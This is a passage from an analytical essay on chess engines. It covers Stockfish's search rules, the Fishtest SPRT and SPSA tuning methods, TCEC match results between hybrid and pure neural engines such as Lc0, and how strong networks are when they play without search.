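Cosmo, who writes chess engines, replied that distillation can improve a network only so far, because the student learns to match its teacher's scores. To go further, developers must run a search with the new network to generate better data, then distil again. Repeating those steps amounts to self-play learning. The blogger answered that Cosmo had misread the original point, which was about how slowly the best level of play improves once a program has reached it.

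Stockfish's recent practice fits parts of both views. Its developers have reused an enormous number of chess positions without running an AlphaZero-style programme of their own, as the blogger would expect. But they have also rescored those positions with a strong Lc0 network, which would be pointless if the old scores were good enough. Stockfish therefore still depends on further learning, but the Lc0 project now does that work.

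### The rules of the search

Stockfish uses rules that people wrote where Lc0 relies on its network's move probabilities. The first of these rules sets the order in which Stockfish tries moves, because the efficiency of alpha-beta search depends on that order. If an earlier, shallower search of the position found a best move, Stockfish tries that move first. It then tries promising captures, preferring to take valuable pieces, followed by quiet moves, which it sorts by how well they have worked elsewhere in the current search. People chose these categories, but the engine records which moves have worked as it searches.

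Late-move reductions use this ordering to save work. Suppose the engine has 12 turns left to search and a list of 30 moves. It might search the first few moves to the full depth and the twentieth to a depth of only eight. If the twentieth move does unexpectedly well, the engine searches it again at full depth. Otherwise it moves on and has saved most of the work. The reduction is larger when more depth remains and when the move is later in the list. Only the move ordering and the numbers in the rule are specific to chess.

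Null-move pruning relies on having the move being nearly always an advantage in chess. Suppose White is to move and is a rook ahead, but Black could have avoided the position earlier by choosing a line worth only +1.0 to White. If this position is worth +1.0 or more to White, Black won't go into it, so its exact score doesn't matter.

To check whether White can reach +1.0, the engine lets White pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches Black's replies to a reduced depth. This takes less computation than searching White's moves until one reaches +1.0. Say Black's best reply wins a pawn and leaves White at +4.0. White is still far above +1.0 after giving Black a free move, so a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, and the engine stops searching the position.

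The assumption fails in zugzwang, where any legal move makes things worse. For example, suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each king defends its own pawn and attacks the other one, so whoever has to move must abandon a pawn and loses the game. If it is White's turn and the engine lets White pass, Black has to abandon its pawn instead, and the search scores a lost position as a win for White. Zugzwang is most common in endings with only kings and pawns, so Stockfish doesn't use the null move when the side to move has no other pieces. That exception is chess knowledge, and the pruning rule would be unsafe without it.

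Correction history, a newer rule, fixes systematic errors in the network's scores during a search. The engine compares the network's score for a position with the score it gets by searching from there, then stores the difference in a table under some feature of the position, such as the arrangement of the pawns. The next time it meets a position with the same feature, it adds the stored correction to the network's score. Stockfish's developers introduced correction history before Stockfish 18 but gave it a prominent place in that release, where they credit it and other refinements with better handling of stalemates and fortresses.

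Suppose White has an extra pawn but the pawns are locked together and White can't make progress. The network gives +1.2, while the search keeps returning +0.4, a difference of −0.8. In a simplified version of the rule, the correction starts at zero and moves an eighth of the way towards the difference after each search. It is −0.1 after the first search and about −0.59 after the tenth. The engine then scores positions with this pawn structure at about +0.6 instead of +1.2. Since the pawns stay locked in thousands of positions further down the tree, a correction learned from a few of them improves the scores of the rest.

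The blogger at girl.surgery described correction history as a way for the engine to adapt while it searches, and Cosmo objected to the word "adapt". Both can be right about the mechanics, because the network's weights don't change during a game, but the engine scores some positions differently after it has searched similar ones. People wrote the rule and chose the features, while the engine learns the corrections from its own computation during a game, so correction history is hard to classify as either learned or written by people.

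Endgame tablebases are exact. Programmers build them by starting from every checkmate and working backwards until they know the result of every position with a given number of pieces. The tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, cover about 424 trillion positions in about 18 terabytes. Symmetry and compression bring this down to about a third of a bit per position. Users who have the tables can connect them to Stockfish, which then looks up the result instead of estimating it. The tables are specific to chess, but they rely only on its rules, not on human judgement.

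### How Fishtest chooses

Stockfish's contributors don't have to agree about which rules are good, because they settle the question with Fishtest, which plays each changed engine against the current one. Most useful changes add only one or two Elo. At one Elo the better version scores about 50.14%, and chance can easily hide such a small lead over tens of thousands of games.

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence as games come in and stops when there is enough. The test compares two hypotheses about the change, one that it gains a and another that it gains b. It calculates the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which is the logarithm of

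(probability of the results if the gain is b) / (probability of the results if the gain is a).

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) starts at zero, rises when the results favour b and falls when they favour a. Fishtest accepts the change if the LLR reaches +2.94 and rejects it at −2.94. Those limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05) and allow a 5% chance of error in each direction.

One real example is a change submitted by Jost Triller, which he, Srdja Matovic and others discuss in the 2025 forum thread *ChatGPT usage in computer chess*. In the test with long thinking times, a was 0.5 and b was 2.5. The changed engine won 82,891 games, lost 81,995 and drew 156,126, a lead of 896 wins in 321,012 games, or 0.97 Elo.

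This looks too low to pass, since 0.97 is closer to 0.5 than to 2.5. But Fishtest states its hypotheses in normalised Elo, which divides the average advantage by the spread of the results. A small lead means more when most games are draws, because luck then has less room to produce it. With the spread in this test, the lead of 0.97 ordinary Elo comes to 2.055 normalised points. For small differences, the ratio is approximately

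LLR ≈ N · (b − a) · (x − (a + b)/2) / 347.4²,

where N is the number of games and x the observed lead in normalised Elo. The result is 321,012 × 2 × 0.555 / 347.4² = 2.95, just over the limit, and the change passed.

The same calculation gives the number of games that Fishtest needs on average. Treating the ratio as a random walk, and assuming the same spread of results as in Triller's test, the figures for a test with these limits are:

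| True gain, ordinary Elo | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 116,000 |
| 1 | 86% | 207,000 |
| 2 | over 99% | 65,000 |

A change worth one Elo takes the longest to test because it falls between the two hypotheses, which are about 0.24 and 1.18 in ordinary Elo. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 327,000 games every time. Fishtest also saves computation by testing changes with short thinking times first, so most bad ones never reach the test with longer times.

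Fishtest tests simplifications and bug fixes differently, by checking whether the change makes the engine weaker. In November 2025 developers fixed a fault that could leave Stockfish stuck during a search. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025) shows that the test compared the hypotheses of a loss of 1.75 and a gain of 0.25, and the fix passed after 126,368 short games and 114,786 long ones. Contributors can use the same kind of test to delete a rule that no longer helps. Unlike most of the research projects in Sutton's essay, Stockfish therefore has a routine way to remove the hand-built complications he warns about.

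Many of the numbers inside the rules come from a procedure called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which the Chessprogramming wiki traces to James Spall's work in the late 1980s and 1990s. Suppose a contributor wants to tune two numbers currently set to 100 and 40. SPSA randomly chooses whether to raise or lower each number, then creates two versions of the engine with opposite changes, such as 105 and 38 in one and 95 and 42 in the other. The versions play each other, and SPSA moves both numbers slightly towards those of the winner. It then repeats the process with new random choices.

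Any single result is mostly luck, but over many thousands of games the useful shifts add up and the random ones tend to cancel. SPSA needs only two versions of the engine for each step, however many numbers it tunes, while testing 200 numbers one at a time would take 400. Xu's pawn multipliers came from a run that tuned seven numbers, of which Xu kept four.

Engine programmers disagree about how far to trust SPSA. In the forum thread *Tuning parameters*, Michael Chaly, a long-standing Stockfish contributor, wrote that it works "surprisingly well" on large sets of parameters and settles surprisingly fast. H. G. Muller, another engine author, expected it to struggle when some combinations of parameters affect playing strength sharply and others hardly affect it. Steps small enough for the sensitive combinations would improve the insensitive ones very slowly. Muller's objection is sound in theory,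 but Chaly is reporting experience with real engines, and combinations that hardly affect playing strength may not be worth tuning.

The girl.surgery blogger and Cosmo also disagreed about SPSA. The blogger emphasised that the method works without a gradient, the calculation of how each number affects the result that neural network training relies on, and Cosmo objected to this description. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since SPSA estimates a gradient from the results of games instead of calculating one from the program's code, as network training does.

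All this takes a lot of donated computing. By June 2026 volunteers had given Fishtest more than 20,200 years of processor time, and their computers had played over 10 billion games, according to the encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)*. That is about a minute of processor time per game. In the first 12 months after Fishtest began, well before it had a neural network, Stockfish gained 120 Elo and rose to the top of all the major rating lists.

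### Human knowledge or computed search?

Fishtest's ten billion games are more than 200 times as many as AlphaZero played against itself to learn chess. It seems odd to call the product of so much computation "human knowledge", and Fishtest resembles a search through possible versions of Stockfish. Contributors propose changes, test games determine which ones are kept, and SPSA tunes the numerical parameters. Contributors don't need to understand why a rule works, and a rule that fails in testing is rejected even if the explanation for it is convincing.

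Deep Blue's builders took many of their rules from expert analysis of lost games. Late-move reductions come from an idea about searching trees rather than from chess expertise, and no grandmaster could say whether the twentieth move should be searched eight turns deep or nine.

Without good proposals, Fishtest would improve Stockfish slowly. AlphaZero adjusted every weight in its network after each batch of games, whereas a 200,000-game test on Fishtest only determines whether one proposed change passes. Random edits to the code would almost never pass, so the process depends on contributors who can guess what is worth trying. They draw on their knowledge of search, of Stockfish's existing code and sometimes, as with zugzwang, of chess.

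A language model wrote Triller's change, which provides some evidence about how much that knowledge is worth. By July 2025, a few of roughly 500 changes suggested by language models had passed the test with short thinking times, and in August one also passed the long test. When Matovic remarked that this sounded like trial and error, Triller replied that people work the same way, "just with a better success ratio". Matovic considered insight and theory a separate method, but agreed that much of computer chess is trial and error.

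One accepted change is weak evidence, especially since it gained only about one Elo in testing and Triller still submitted the successful candidates to Fishtest by hand. The models of mid-2025 are also out of date. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude had written the code for Hogarth's Sable, a working hybrid engine built in about a week. Hogarth designed the approach and checked the engine's strength at every step, and hybrid engines were already familiar, so Sable is better evidence that AI can implement known ideas than that it can find new ones.

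The search rules are probably best described as human proposals that computation has selected and tuned. The balance between human and computational contributions varies from rule to rule. People supplied the idea of the null move and its exception for pawn endings, while games determined how much to reduce the depth. In correction history, even the stored values are computed during play. If language models learn to propose changes as well as Stockfish's contributors do, the whole process could run on computation alone. It would then be a form of the search and learning that Sutton recommends, even though the program would still be full of rules specific to chess.

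## Do hybrid engines beat pure neural engines?

Hybrid engines have led pure neural engines since the autumn of 2020, when Stockfish first entered the TCEC championship with a neural evaluation. Stockfish won every season from then until April 2026. In each final against Lc0, it scored between 52 and 58.5 points out of 100. When Stockfish still used its hand-written evaluation, it was about level with Lc0 at TCEC and clearly behind AlphaZero in DeepMind's own tests.

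### AlphaZero against Stockfish 8

In their 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of 100 Elo. Both programs had one minute per move. AlphaZero used a single machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. Stockfish ran 64 threads on ordinary processors, with a one-gigabyte hash table to store results for positions it had already searched. The two programs also played 100 games from each of twelve popular openings, and AlphaZero won 290 of those 1,200 games and lost 24.

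Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to most of these conditions in a statement that Doggers published in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it spend extra time at critical moments, which it can't do with a fixed minute per move. The version was a year old, it was running far more threads than anyone had properly tested, and its hash table was much too small for that many threads. Romstad expected a higher share of draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained about the hardware, comparing AlphaZero's to a supercomputer and Stockfish's to a laptop.

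DeepMind addressed most of this in a second match, played in early 2018 and published that December. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish could therefore manage its own time, while AlphaZero spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. Stockfish used the settings from TCEC's 2016 final, which the Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* page lists as 44 threads on 44 processor cores, a 32-gigabyte hash table and endgame tablebases for up to six pieces. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

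That is a lead of 52 Elo, about half the lead in the first match. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted, so the original conditions probably did exaggerate AlphaZero's superiority. But AlphaZero still won easily. Silver and colleagues report that it also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. According to the supplement to their paper, quoted in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019), AlphaZero won a further match of 100 games from each of the 50 openings in TCEC's 2016 final. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Pete's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that Stockfish moved ahead only at time odds of thirty to one.

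The complaint that AlphaZero ran on a supercomputer was also overstated, at least for the match itself. Silver and colleagues compare one of AlphaZero's four TPUs in speed to a Titan V, a professional graphics card. ChessBase pointed out that a $1,200 consumer card was nearly as fast, so four would have cost about $4,800. Training took far more hardware, though, and Romstad had reason to call the preprint's "four hours" of learning misleading.

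In both matches, a pure neural engine played an engine with a hand-written evaluation, so neither match is evidence about hybrids. ChessBase reported in 2018 that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said the company had already developed a stronger AlphaZero. AlphaZero's code is private, however, so the comparison with hybrids has to rely on Lc0.

### The TCEC finals

Chessdom, a chess news site, organises the championship, according to TCEC. The top two engines in its Premier Division play a Superfinal of 100 games. In Season 21, for example, each engine had 120 minutes per game, plus 10 seconds per move, according to Lichess' *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal*. The scores below for Stockfish's titles are calculated from the wins, draws and losses that Chessdom lists. The scores for the two seasons Stockfish lost come from a list that Uri Blass posted in Uski's forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026).

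| Season | Ended | Stockfish's evaluation | Opponent | Stockfish's score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2019 | Hand-written | Lc0 | 50.5–49.5 | +3 |
| 15 | 2019 | Hand-written | Lc0 | 46.5–53.5 | −24 |
| 16 | 2019 | Hand-written | AllieStein | 54.5–45.5 | +31 |
| 17 | 2020 | Hand-written | Lc0 | 47.5–52.5 | −17 |
| 18 | 2020 | Hand-written | Lc0 | 53.5–46.5 | +24 |
| 19 | 2020 | Neural | Lc0 | 54.5–45.5 | +31 |
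| 20 | 2021 | Neural | Lc0 | 53–47 | +21 |
| 21 | 2021 | Neural | Lc0 | 56–44 | +42 |
| 22 | 2022 | Neural | KomodoDragon | 59.5–40.5 | +67 |
| 23 | 2022 | Neural | Lc0 | 58.5–41.5 | +60 |
| 24 | 2023 | Neural | Lc0 | 52–48 | +14 |
| 25 | 2023 | Neural | Lc0 | 52–48 | +14 |
| 26 | 2024 | Neural | Lc0 | 57–43 | +49 |
| 27 | 2025 | Neural | Lc0 | 58.5–41.5 | +60 |
| 28 | 2025 | Neural | Lc0 | 57.5–42.5 | +53 |
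| 29 | 2026 | Neural | Reckless | 59–41 | +63 |

AllieStein was another pure neural engine. KomodoDragon and Reckless are hybrids like Stockfish, so the finals of Seasons 22 and 29 were each between two hybrids.

Stockfish scored 198 points out of 400 (49.5%) against Lc0 in four TCEC finals with its hand-written evaluation. Since adopting a network, it has scored 499 out of 900 (55.4%) in nine finals against Lc0, a lead of 38 Elo. The improvement is probably too large to be luck, though TCEC's machines and openings changed over the same period. It is smaller than the roughly 90 Elo that the network added in the developers' tests in August 2020, but Lc0 was improving too, and gains against an older version of the same engine often shrink against a different opponent.

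Stockfish had already won Season 18 before its developers adopted the network, so the network can't have caused that win. But the lead was only 24 Elo, a gap that can easily arise by chance in a single match.

### Why the openings are unbalanced

Strong engines draw most games that start from ordinary openings, so TCEC starts each game from a position that gives one side an advantage. The engines play each position twice, switching sides, so each gets the better side once.

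Suppose White starts with an advantage of a little over a pawn. If Stockfish and Lc0 both win as White, the pair is tied 1–1. If Stockfish wins as White and then draws as Black, it wins the pair 1.5–0.5. A pair therefore tests how well each engine exploits an advantage and defends against one. If the advantage is too large, either engine would win from the better side. The African Chess Confederation describes the final of Season 23 as starting with a "busted" opening of this kind. In that season's Premier Division, some openings had evaluations as high as +2, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish takes 1-point lead in TCEC Premier Division*.

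These openings strongly affect the measured lead. The Season 20 final was level after 70 games, with five wins each, as the grandmaster Matthew Sadler recounts in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 games and lost three. The first 70 games imply no lead, while the last 30 imply a lead of 70 Elo.

Thirty games are too few to prove much, but Season 19 had followed the same pattern. Sadler writes that the scores were still level at game 51, and that as the openings became more unbalanced, Lc0 won less often from superior positions than Stockfish did. This could mean TCEC's format favours Stockfish. A search that examines hundreds of millions of positions a second seems well suited to positions where one side has to attack accurately and the other has to find the only defence.

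Results in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Stockfish beat Lc0 in the final of each of TCEC's four "Fischer Random Double" events, held between 2023 and 2025, but its combined score from Chessdom's figures was only 62 wins, 88 draws and 50 losses. That is 53%, or about 21 Elo, and 200 games are too few to distinguish it reliably from an even score. But AlphaZero had no trouble with TCEC's openings in 2018, when its opponent had a hand-written evaluation, so pure neural engines don't always do badly in unbalanced positions.

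### How much a 100-game match can tell

A score of 59–41 converts to a lead of about 63 Elo and one of 52–48 to about 14. To estimate how far luck could have moved these scores, treat the games as independent. The standard error of the score is then

√((w + d/4 − s²) / N),

where w is the share of games won, d the share drawn, s the score as a fraction and N the number of games. In Season 29 Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23, so the standard error is

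√((0.41 + 0.09 − 0.348) / 100) ≈ 0.039.

The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the score. Here it runs from 51% to 67%, or from 10 to 120 Elo. For Season 25, with 27 wins, 50 draws and 23 losses, the range is −34 to +63 Elo. By this calculation, the 52–48 result doesn't establish which engine was stronger.

The games aren't independent, however, because they come in pairs. When Stockfish loses from the bad side of a very unbalanced opening, it will probably win from the good side, and the two results cancel. If Stockfish won the return game after each of its 23 losses in Season 29, those 23 pairs were level. The other 27 pairs contain 18 wins and 36 draws, so Stockfish won 18 of them and drew the other nine. Using pairs instead of single games reduces the standard error of the total from 3.9 points to 1.7 and narrows the 95% range to about 40–87 Elo. The true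 uncertainty probably lies between these two estimates.

Combining matches helps more. Even if we treat the games as independent, the 900 games between Lc0 and the neural Stockfish put Stockfish's lead between 24 and 52 Elo. That lead is therefore well established under TCEC's conditions, although almost no single season is enough to establish it.

### Processors against graphics cards

TCEC runs each kind of engine on the hardware it was built for. Stockfish gets a machine with many processor cores, and Lc0 gets graphics cards. In *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*, Chessdom announced much more powerful hardware for Season 28. It called the new machine "a MONSTER" but gave no specifications.

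Around the start of 2026, a forum user named Uski wrote in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* that Lc0's hardware at TCEC and at Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship (CCC) was two A100 cards and eight RTX 5090s. Uski estimated that the eight RTX 5090s cost about €20,000 and thought Stockfish would perform as well on a €500 processor, but cited no match to support this. The processor machines at these events also cost far more than €500, so the price difference is smaller than in Uski's example.

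Organisers could match the hardware by price, but prices depend on the market as well as on speed. In 2018 a professional card and a much cheaper consumer card would have run AlphaZero's network at nearly the same speed. Matching the hardware by electrical power is less arbitrary. Nvidia rates an RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so eight of them can draw 4,600 watts, while AMD rates the €500 processor that Uski had in mind at 120 watts. Equal power would leave Lc0 with far fewer cards, unless its opponent ran on a large server.

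Lc0 would probably do worst if both engines were given the same number of operations. At 50,000 positions a second and 6 billion multiplications per position, it would perform 300 trillion multiplications a second on two A100s. Stockfish's first network needed about 18,500 operations after a quiet move, or about 9 trillion a second at 500 million positions a second. Even if the current network needs several times as many, Stockfish would do much less arithmetic than Lc0. Lc0's design uses so much arithmetic because graphics cards do simple arithmetic in bulk more efficiently than CPUs, and equalising the number of operations would take that advantage away.

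So it seems unlikely that Stockfish leads because TCEC gives Lc0 too little hardware. In the same thread as Blass's list, forum member Graham Banks complained that Lc0 gets too much: "Giving LCZero so much GPU power is like tying a rocket to a horse." A long match at equal power, with both ordinary and unbalanced openings, would be better evidence than any of these estimates.

### Rating lists and other tournaments

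The gap looks much larger on the CCRL rating list. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a 2026 study of chess-playing language models, cites the list's ratings for 19 April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Lc0. A 208-point lead means an expected score of 77%, far higher than Stockfish has scored against Lc0 in any TCEC final. By contrast, Chessdom's *Stockfish takes the sole lead at TCEC Swiss 8* reported in 2025 that Stockfish's rating had passed 3700 and Lc0's was about to.

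Hardware probably explains much of the difference. CCRL's volunteers test engines on ordinary computers, without graphics cards comparable to those Lc0 gets at TCEC. A rating also depends on results against the whole list, so an engine that beats weak opponents less often will rank lower even if it does well against the leader. The CCRL figures may be more relevant for someone with a normal desktop computer, but they are a poor guide to which design is better when both have expensive hardware.

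Lc0 has beaten Stockfish in some shorter events. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on the transformer networks that Lc0 now uses, reports that Lc0 defeated Stockfish in the final of a TCEC Cup, a knockout tournament, and won two Swiss tournaments, where engines meet opponents with similar scores. But Stockfish has won 12 of the 16 Cups and five of the nine Swiss events, according to Chessdom's lists. Cup finals are short (the most recent had 22 games), so upsets are more likely. Winning a Swiss depends largely on how many points an engine takes from weaker opponents.

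Lc0 was last of the six CCC semifinalists after 52 games in early 2026, according to scores Uski posted. It had 23 points, Stockfish had 30, and the hybrids Torch, Reckless, Obsidian and PlentyChess were in between. Lc0 had done even worse earlier because of a faulty installation, which the organisers corrected before replaying the event.

### How Lc0 has changed

Lc0 is much stronger than the AlphaZero of 2018. Maharaj and colleagues wrote in 2021 that longer training and a series of improvements had already taken it far beyond that level. One improvement was the addition of "squeeze-and-excitation" layers, which summarise the whole board and use the summary to strengthen or weaken the patterns the network has detected. This partly makes up for the fact that each convolution combines information only from nearby squares.

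Lc0 can also use endgame tablebases, so it is no longer purely neural. Endgame skill matters less in matches between Lc0 and Stockfish because both can look up the result once few enough pieces are left, so they have to outplay each other before then.

The largest change was the move to transformers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines an Lc0 network that takes each of the 64 squares as a separate input, represented by 768 numbers. The network has 15 layers, and in each layer 24 attention heads calculate how much information every square should take from every other. One head might learn to connect squares on the same diagonal, and another to connect squares a knight's move apart.

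Attention doesn't automatically account for the board's layout. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by members of the Lc0 project, found that a network's strength depends heavily on how designers represent the positions of squares in the attention calculation. The team compared three methods and chose one that lets the network learn how each pair of squares relates. People chose this structure because it suits chess, although self-play still sets the weights.

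*Chessformer* measures how much the new design adds to the complete engine. It pits two versions of Lc0 against each other, one using a convolutional network with 195 million weights and the other a transformer with 191 million, in 2,000 games across three time controls. The transformer version was more than 100 Elo stronger at each time control. For comparison, the paper cites a gain of about 46 Elo between Stockfish 16 and 17, which took 14 months of work.

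A hundred points from a better network is therefore a large gain, but well below the nearly 300 that the Lc0 project reported without search. The networks and test conditions differed, but a smaller gain with search is to be expected, because looking ahead corrects some of a weaker network's mistakes.

### Has the gap widened?

Lc0 had transformers by Season 26, in 2024, and Stockfish went on to win by more than it had in the two previous finals. This table groups their nine matches since Stockfish adopted its network:

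| Seasons | Stockfish's average score | Elo lead | Draws per 100 games | Stockfish's share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–21 | 54.5 | 31 | 75 | 68% |
| 23–25 | 54.2 | 29 | 59 | 60% |
| 26–28 | 57.7 | 54 | 47 | 65% |

The Elo lead nearly doubled in the last three matches, but there were also fewer draws, which would enlarge the lead even if Stockfish's superiority hadn't changed. Stockfish's share of the decisive games shows no clear trend, but this measure is also imperfect, because very unbalanced openings add equal numbers of wins and losses and pull the share towards 50%. The increase in the average score is small enough to be luck. The safest conclusion is that both engines became much stronger and Stockfish kept its lead, which may have widened somewhat after 2023.

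Lc0 has lost ground more clearly to the other hybrids. My TCEC Experience (2023), a blog that follows the championship, reports that in the Season 25 Premier Division, Stockfish, Lc0 and KomodoDragon lost none of their 90 game pairs against the other five engines. Two years later, Lc0 had to win its last game, against a newcomer called Integral, to reach the Season 28 final, and it finished one point ahead of Integral (Chessdom, *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday*).

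Lc0 missed the final in Season 29. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the leading scores in the Premier Division, out of 56 games, as 35 for Stockfish, 34 for Reckless and 31 for Lc0. Lc0 drew its eight-game match with Stockfish 4–4, according to Uski, while Reckless lost its own 3.5–4.5. Lc0 failed to qualify because it scored only 27 out of 48 against engines other than Stockfish, while Reckless scored 30.5. Blass noted that Lc0 had never scored as badly in a final against Stockfish as Reckless did with its 41 points, so Lc0 may still be the harder opponent for Stockfish.

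Reckless is useful evidence because it helps separate the strength of the hybrid design from the effect of Stockfish's enormous testing effort. Its author, Arseniy Surkov, first applied to enter TCEC in August 2024 and developed the engine with two collaborators, known as Peregrine and Styx. It came 22nd in one Swiss tournament in 2025 and eighth in the next, then finished second in the Premier Division in early 2026. A small team thus took a new hybrid past Lc0 in under two years. Stockfish's code is public, so the team could study search rules that its contributors had spent years testing. Lc0's developers have fewer engines like theirs to learn from.

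## How strong is a neural network that does not search?

An AlphaZero-style network can play chess without search. The program runs the network once on the current position and plays the move with the highest probability. Comparing the network's strength with and without search isolates what the search adds, something a match between complete engines can't do.

Braun made this comparison with a small network of 6.3 million weights. The network played against versions of Stockfish 13 that were each limited to a fixed number of positions per move. The strengths of these versions were known, so all the results are on one scale.

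| Simulated lines per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search added almost 1,600 Elo, half of it from the first 100 lines. The later gains may be slightly too low, because in the last two rows Braun ran 4 or 16 lines at once, so the program started each line before it knew the results of the others.

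### DeepMind's searchless network

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tried to distil Stockfish, including its search, into a single network. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and gave Stockfish 16 up to 50 milliseconds to score each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

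The team then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these scores as winning percentages. Its input is a position, written as 77 characters of text, and one legal move. Its output is a probability for each of 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected percentage. It never examines the opponent's replies. The design contains almost no chess knowledge, and doesn't even flip the board when Black is to move.

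The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates the same network at 2682, based on games against weakened versions of Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two Lichess ratings differ because people resign lost games that a program would play on, people and programs rarely play each other, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

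In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks like this because online blitz ratings run high and nobody has tested one at classical time controls. They found only five other games against a person, all won without search by Lc0's BT4 network and reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). The opponent was rated a little over 2100. Ignoring draws, a player 200 points stronger would win five games in a row about a quarter of the time, so a network well below grandmaster level could have achieved this result.

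DeepMind's network also had trouble finishing games. Its input leaves out earlier positions, so it couldn't detect when a move would allow a draw by repetition, and the team had to add a check for that. In completely won positions, many moves scored close to 100%, and the program sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. The team let Stockfish choose the move when the top five all scored above 99%, so the 2895 rating includes some help from Stockfish's search.

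The network was much weaker than Stockfish, its teacher. In the team's own tournament, Stockfish was rated 2706 with 50 milliseconds per legal move and the network was rated 2299, a gap at which the network would score about 9% against Stockfish. Larger versions of the network were stronger, with one of 9 million weights rated 2007 and one of 136 million rated 2224. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't tell whether more scale alone would close the gap with Stockfish.

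### Lc0's networks without search

The first version of the DeepMind paper compared its network with AlphaZero's, which dated from 2017, and left out Lc0's newer ones. Two weeks later Lc0 (2024) published the missing comparison, on Lichess puzzles rated 2200 to 2800. Lc0's latest networks solved more of the puzzles than DeepMind's network, while AlphaZero's did about as well as an old Lc0 network with the same architecture. Lc0's BT4 network did better with a single run to choose each move than DeepMind's did with one run for every legal move. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* also objected to the paper's omission of Lc0's newer networks.

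Ruoss and colleagues accepted the point in a revised version of their paper, now titled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They added that Lc0's explicit goal was strong play, whereas theirs was to find out whether a standard transformer could approximate a search.

Games support Lc0's objection too. *Chessformer* reports a tournament with 200 games between each pair of programs, on a scale that fixes DeepMind's network at 2299:

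| Network | Runs per move | Rating | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lc0 transformer | One | 2374 | 7.6 billion |
| Lc0 transformer | One per legal move | 2466 | 152 billion |
| DeepMind transformer | One per legal move | 2299 | 427 billion |
| Lc0 convolutional | One | 2096 | 12.5 billion |
| Lc0 convolutional | One per legal move | 2168 | 249 billion |

The 75-point lead in the first row is less certain than the 56-fold saving in computation, because the margins of error are nearly 40 points.

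Part of that saving comes from engineered structure. The Lc0 team found that letting the network learn how each pair of squares relates made it play as if it were 50% larger. Letting those relations vary with the position produced the same gain again but reduced speed by 10%. But the two teams also used different training data, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to design.

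### What a single run misses

A network without search does worst when it has to calculate a long forced line. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five, which take nine turns counting the defender's. When it failed, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time, so even a small search would often have tried that move.

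They also trained BT4 further through self-play, still without search, and their best version gained roughly 17 Elo after about 2,000 training steps. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lost about 260 Elo in games. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for ratings, and Lc0's 2024 comparison would be weak evidence without the later games.

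A single run of a neural network sometimes judges a position better than an enormous search does. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a game in which Lc0, in a lost position, built a fortress against Stockfish. The paper's largest network, run once, gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A fortress holds however long the opponent manoeuvres, so searching deeper helps little unless the evaluation recognises the fortress.

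A network that plays without search may still do something resembling calculation. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one Lc0 network had learned to represent good moves several turns ahead. In another study they cite, an Lc0 network often identified a winning move in its middle layers, but the last layer favoured a safer one.

### How much search can training replace?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search additional training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. Hex suits this experiment because the board can be any size and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gives the ratings a fixed reference point. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, then varied the number of positions that some of the 9×9 players searched per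 move from 1 to 512. A player trained with ten times as much computation needed about one-fifteenth as much search computation to reach the same strength.

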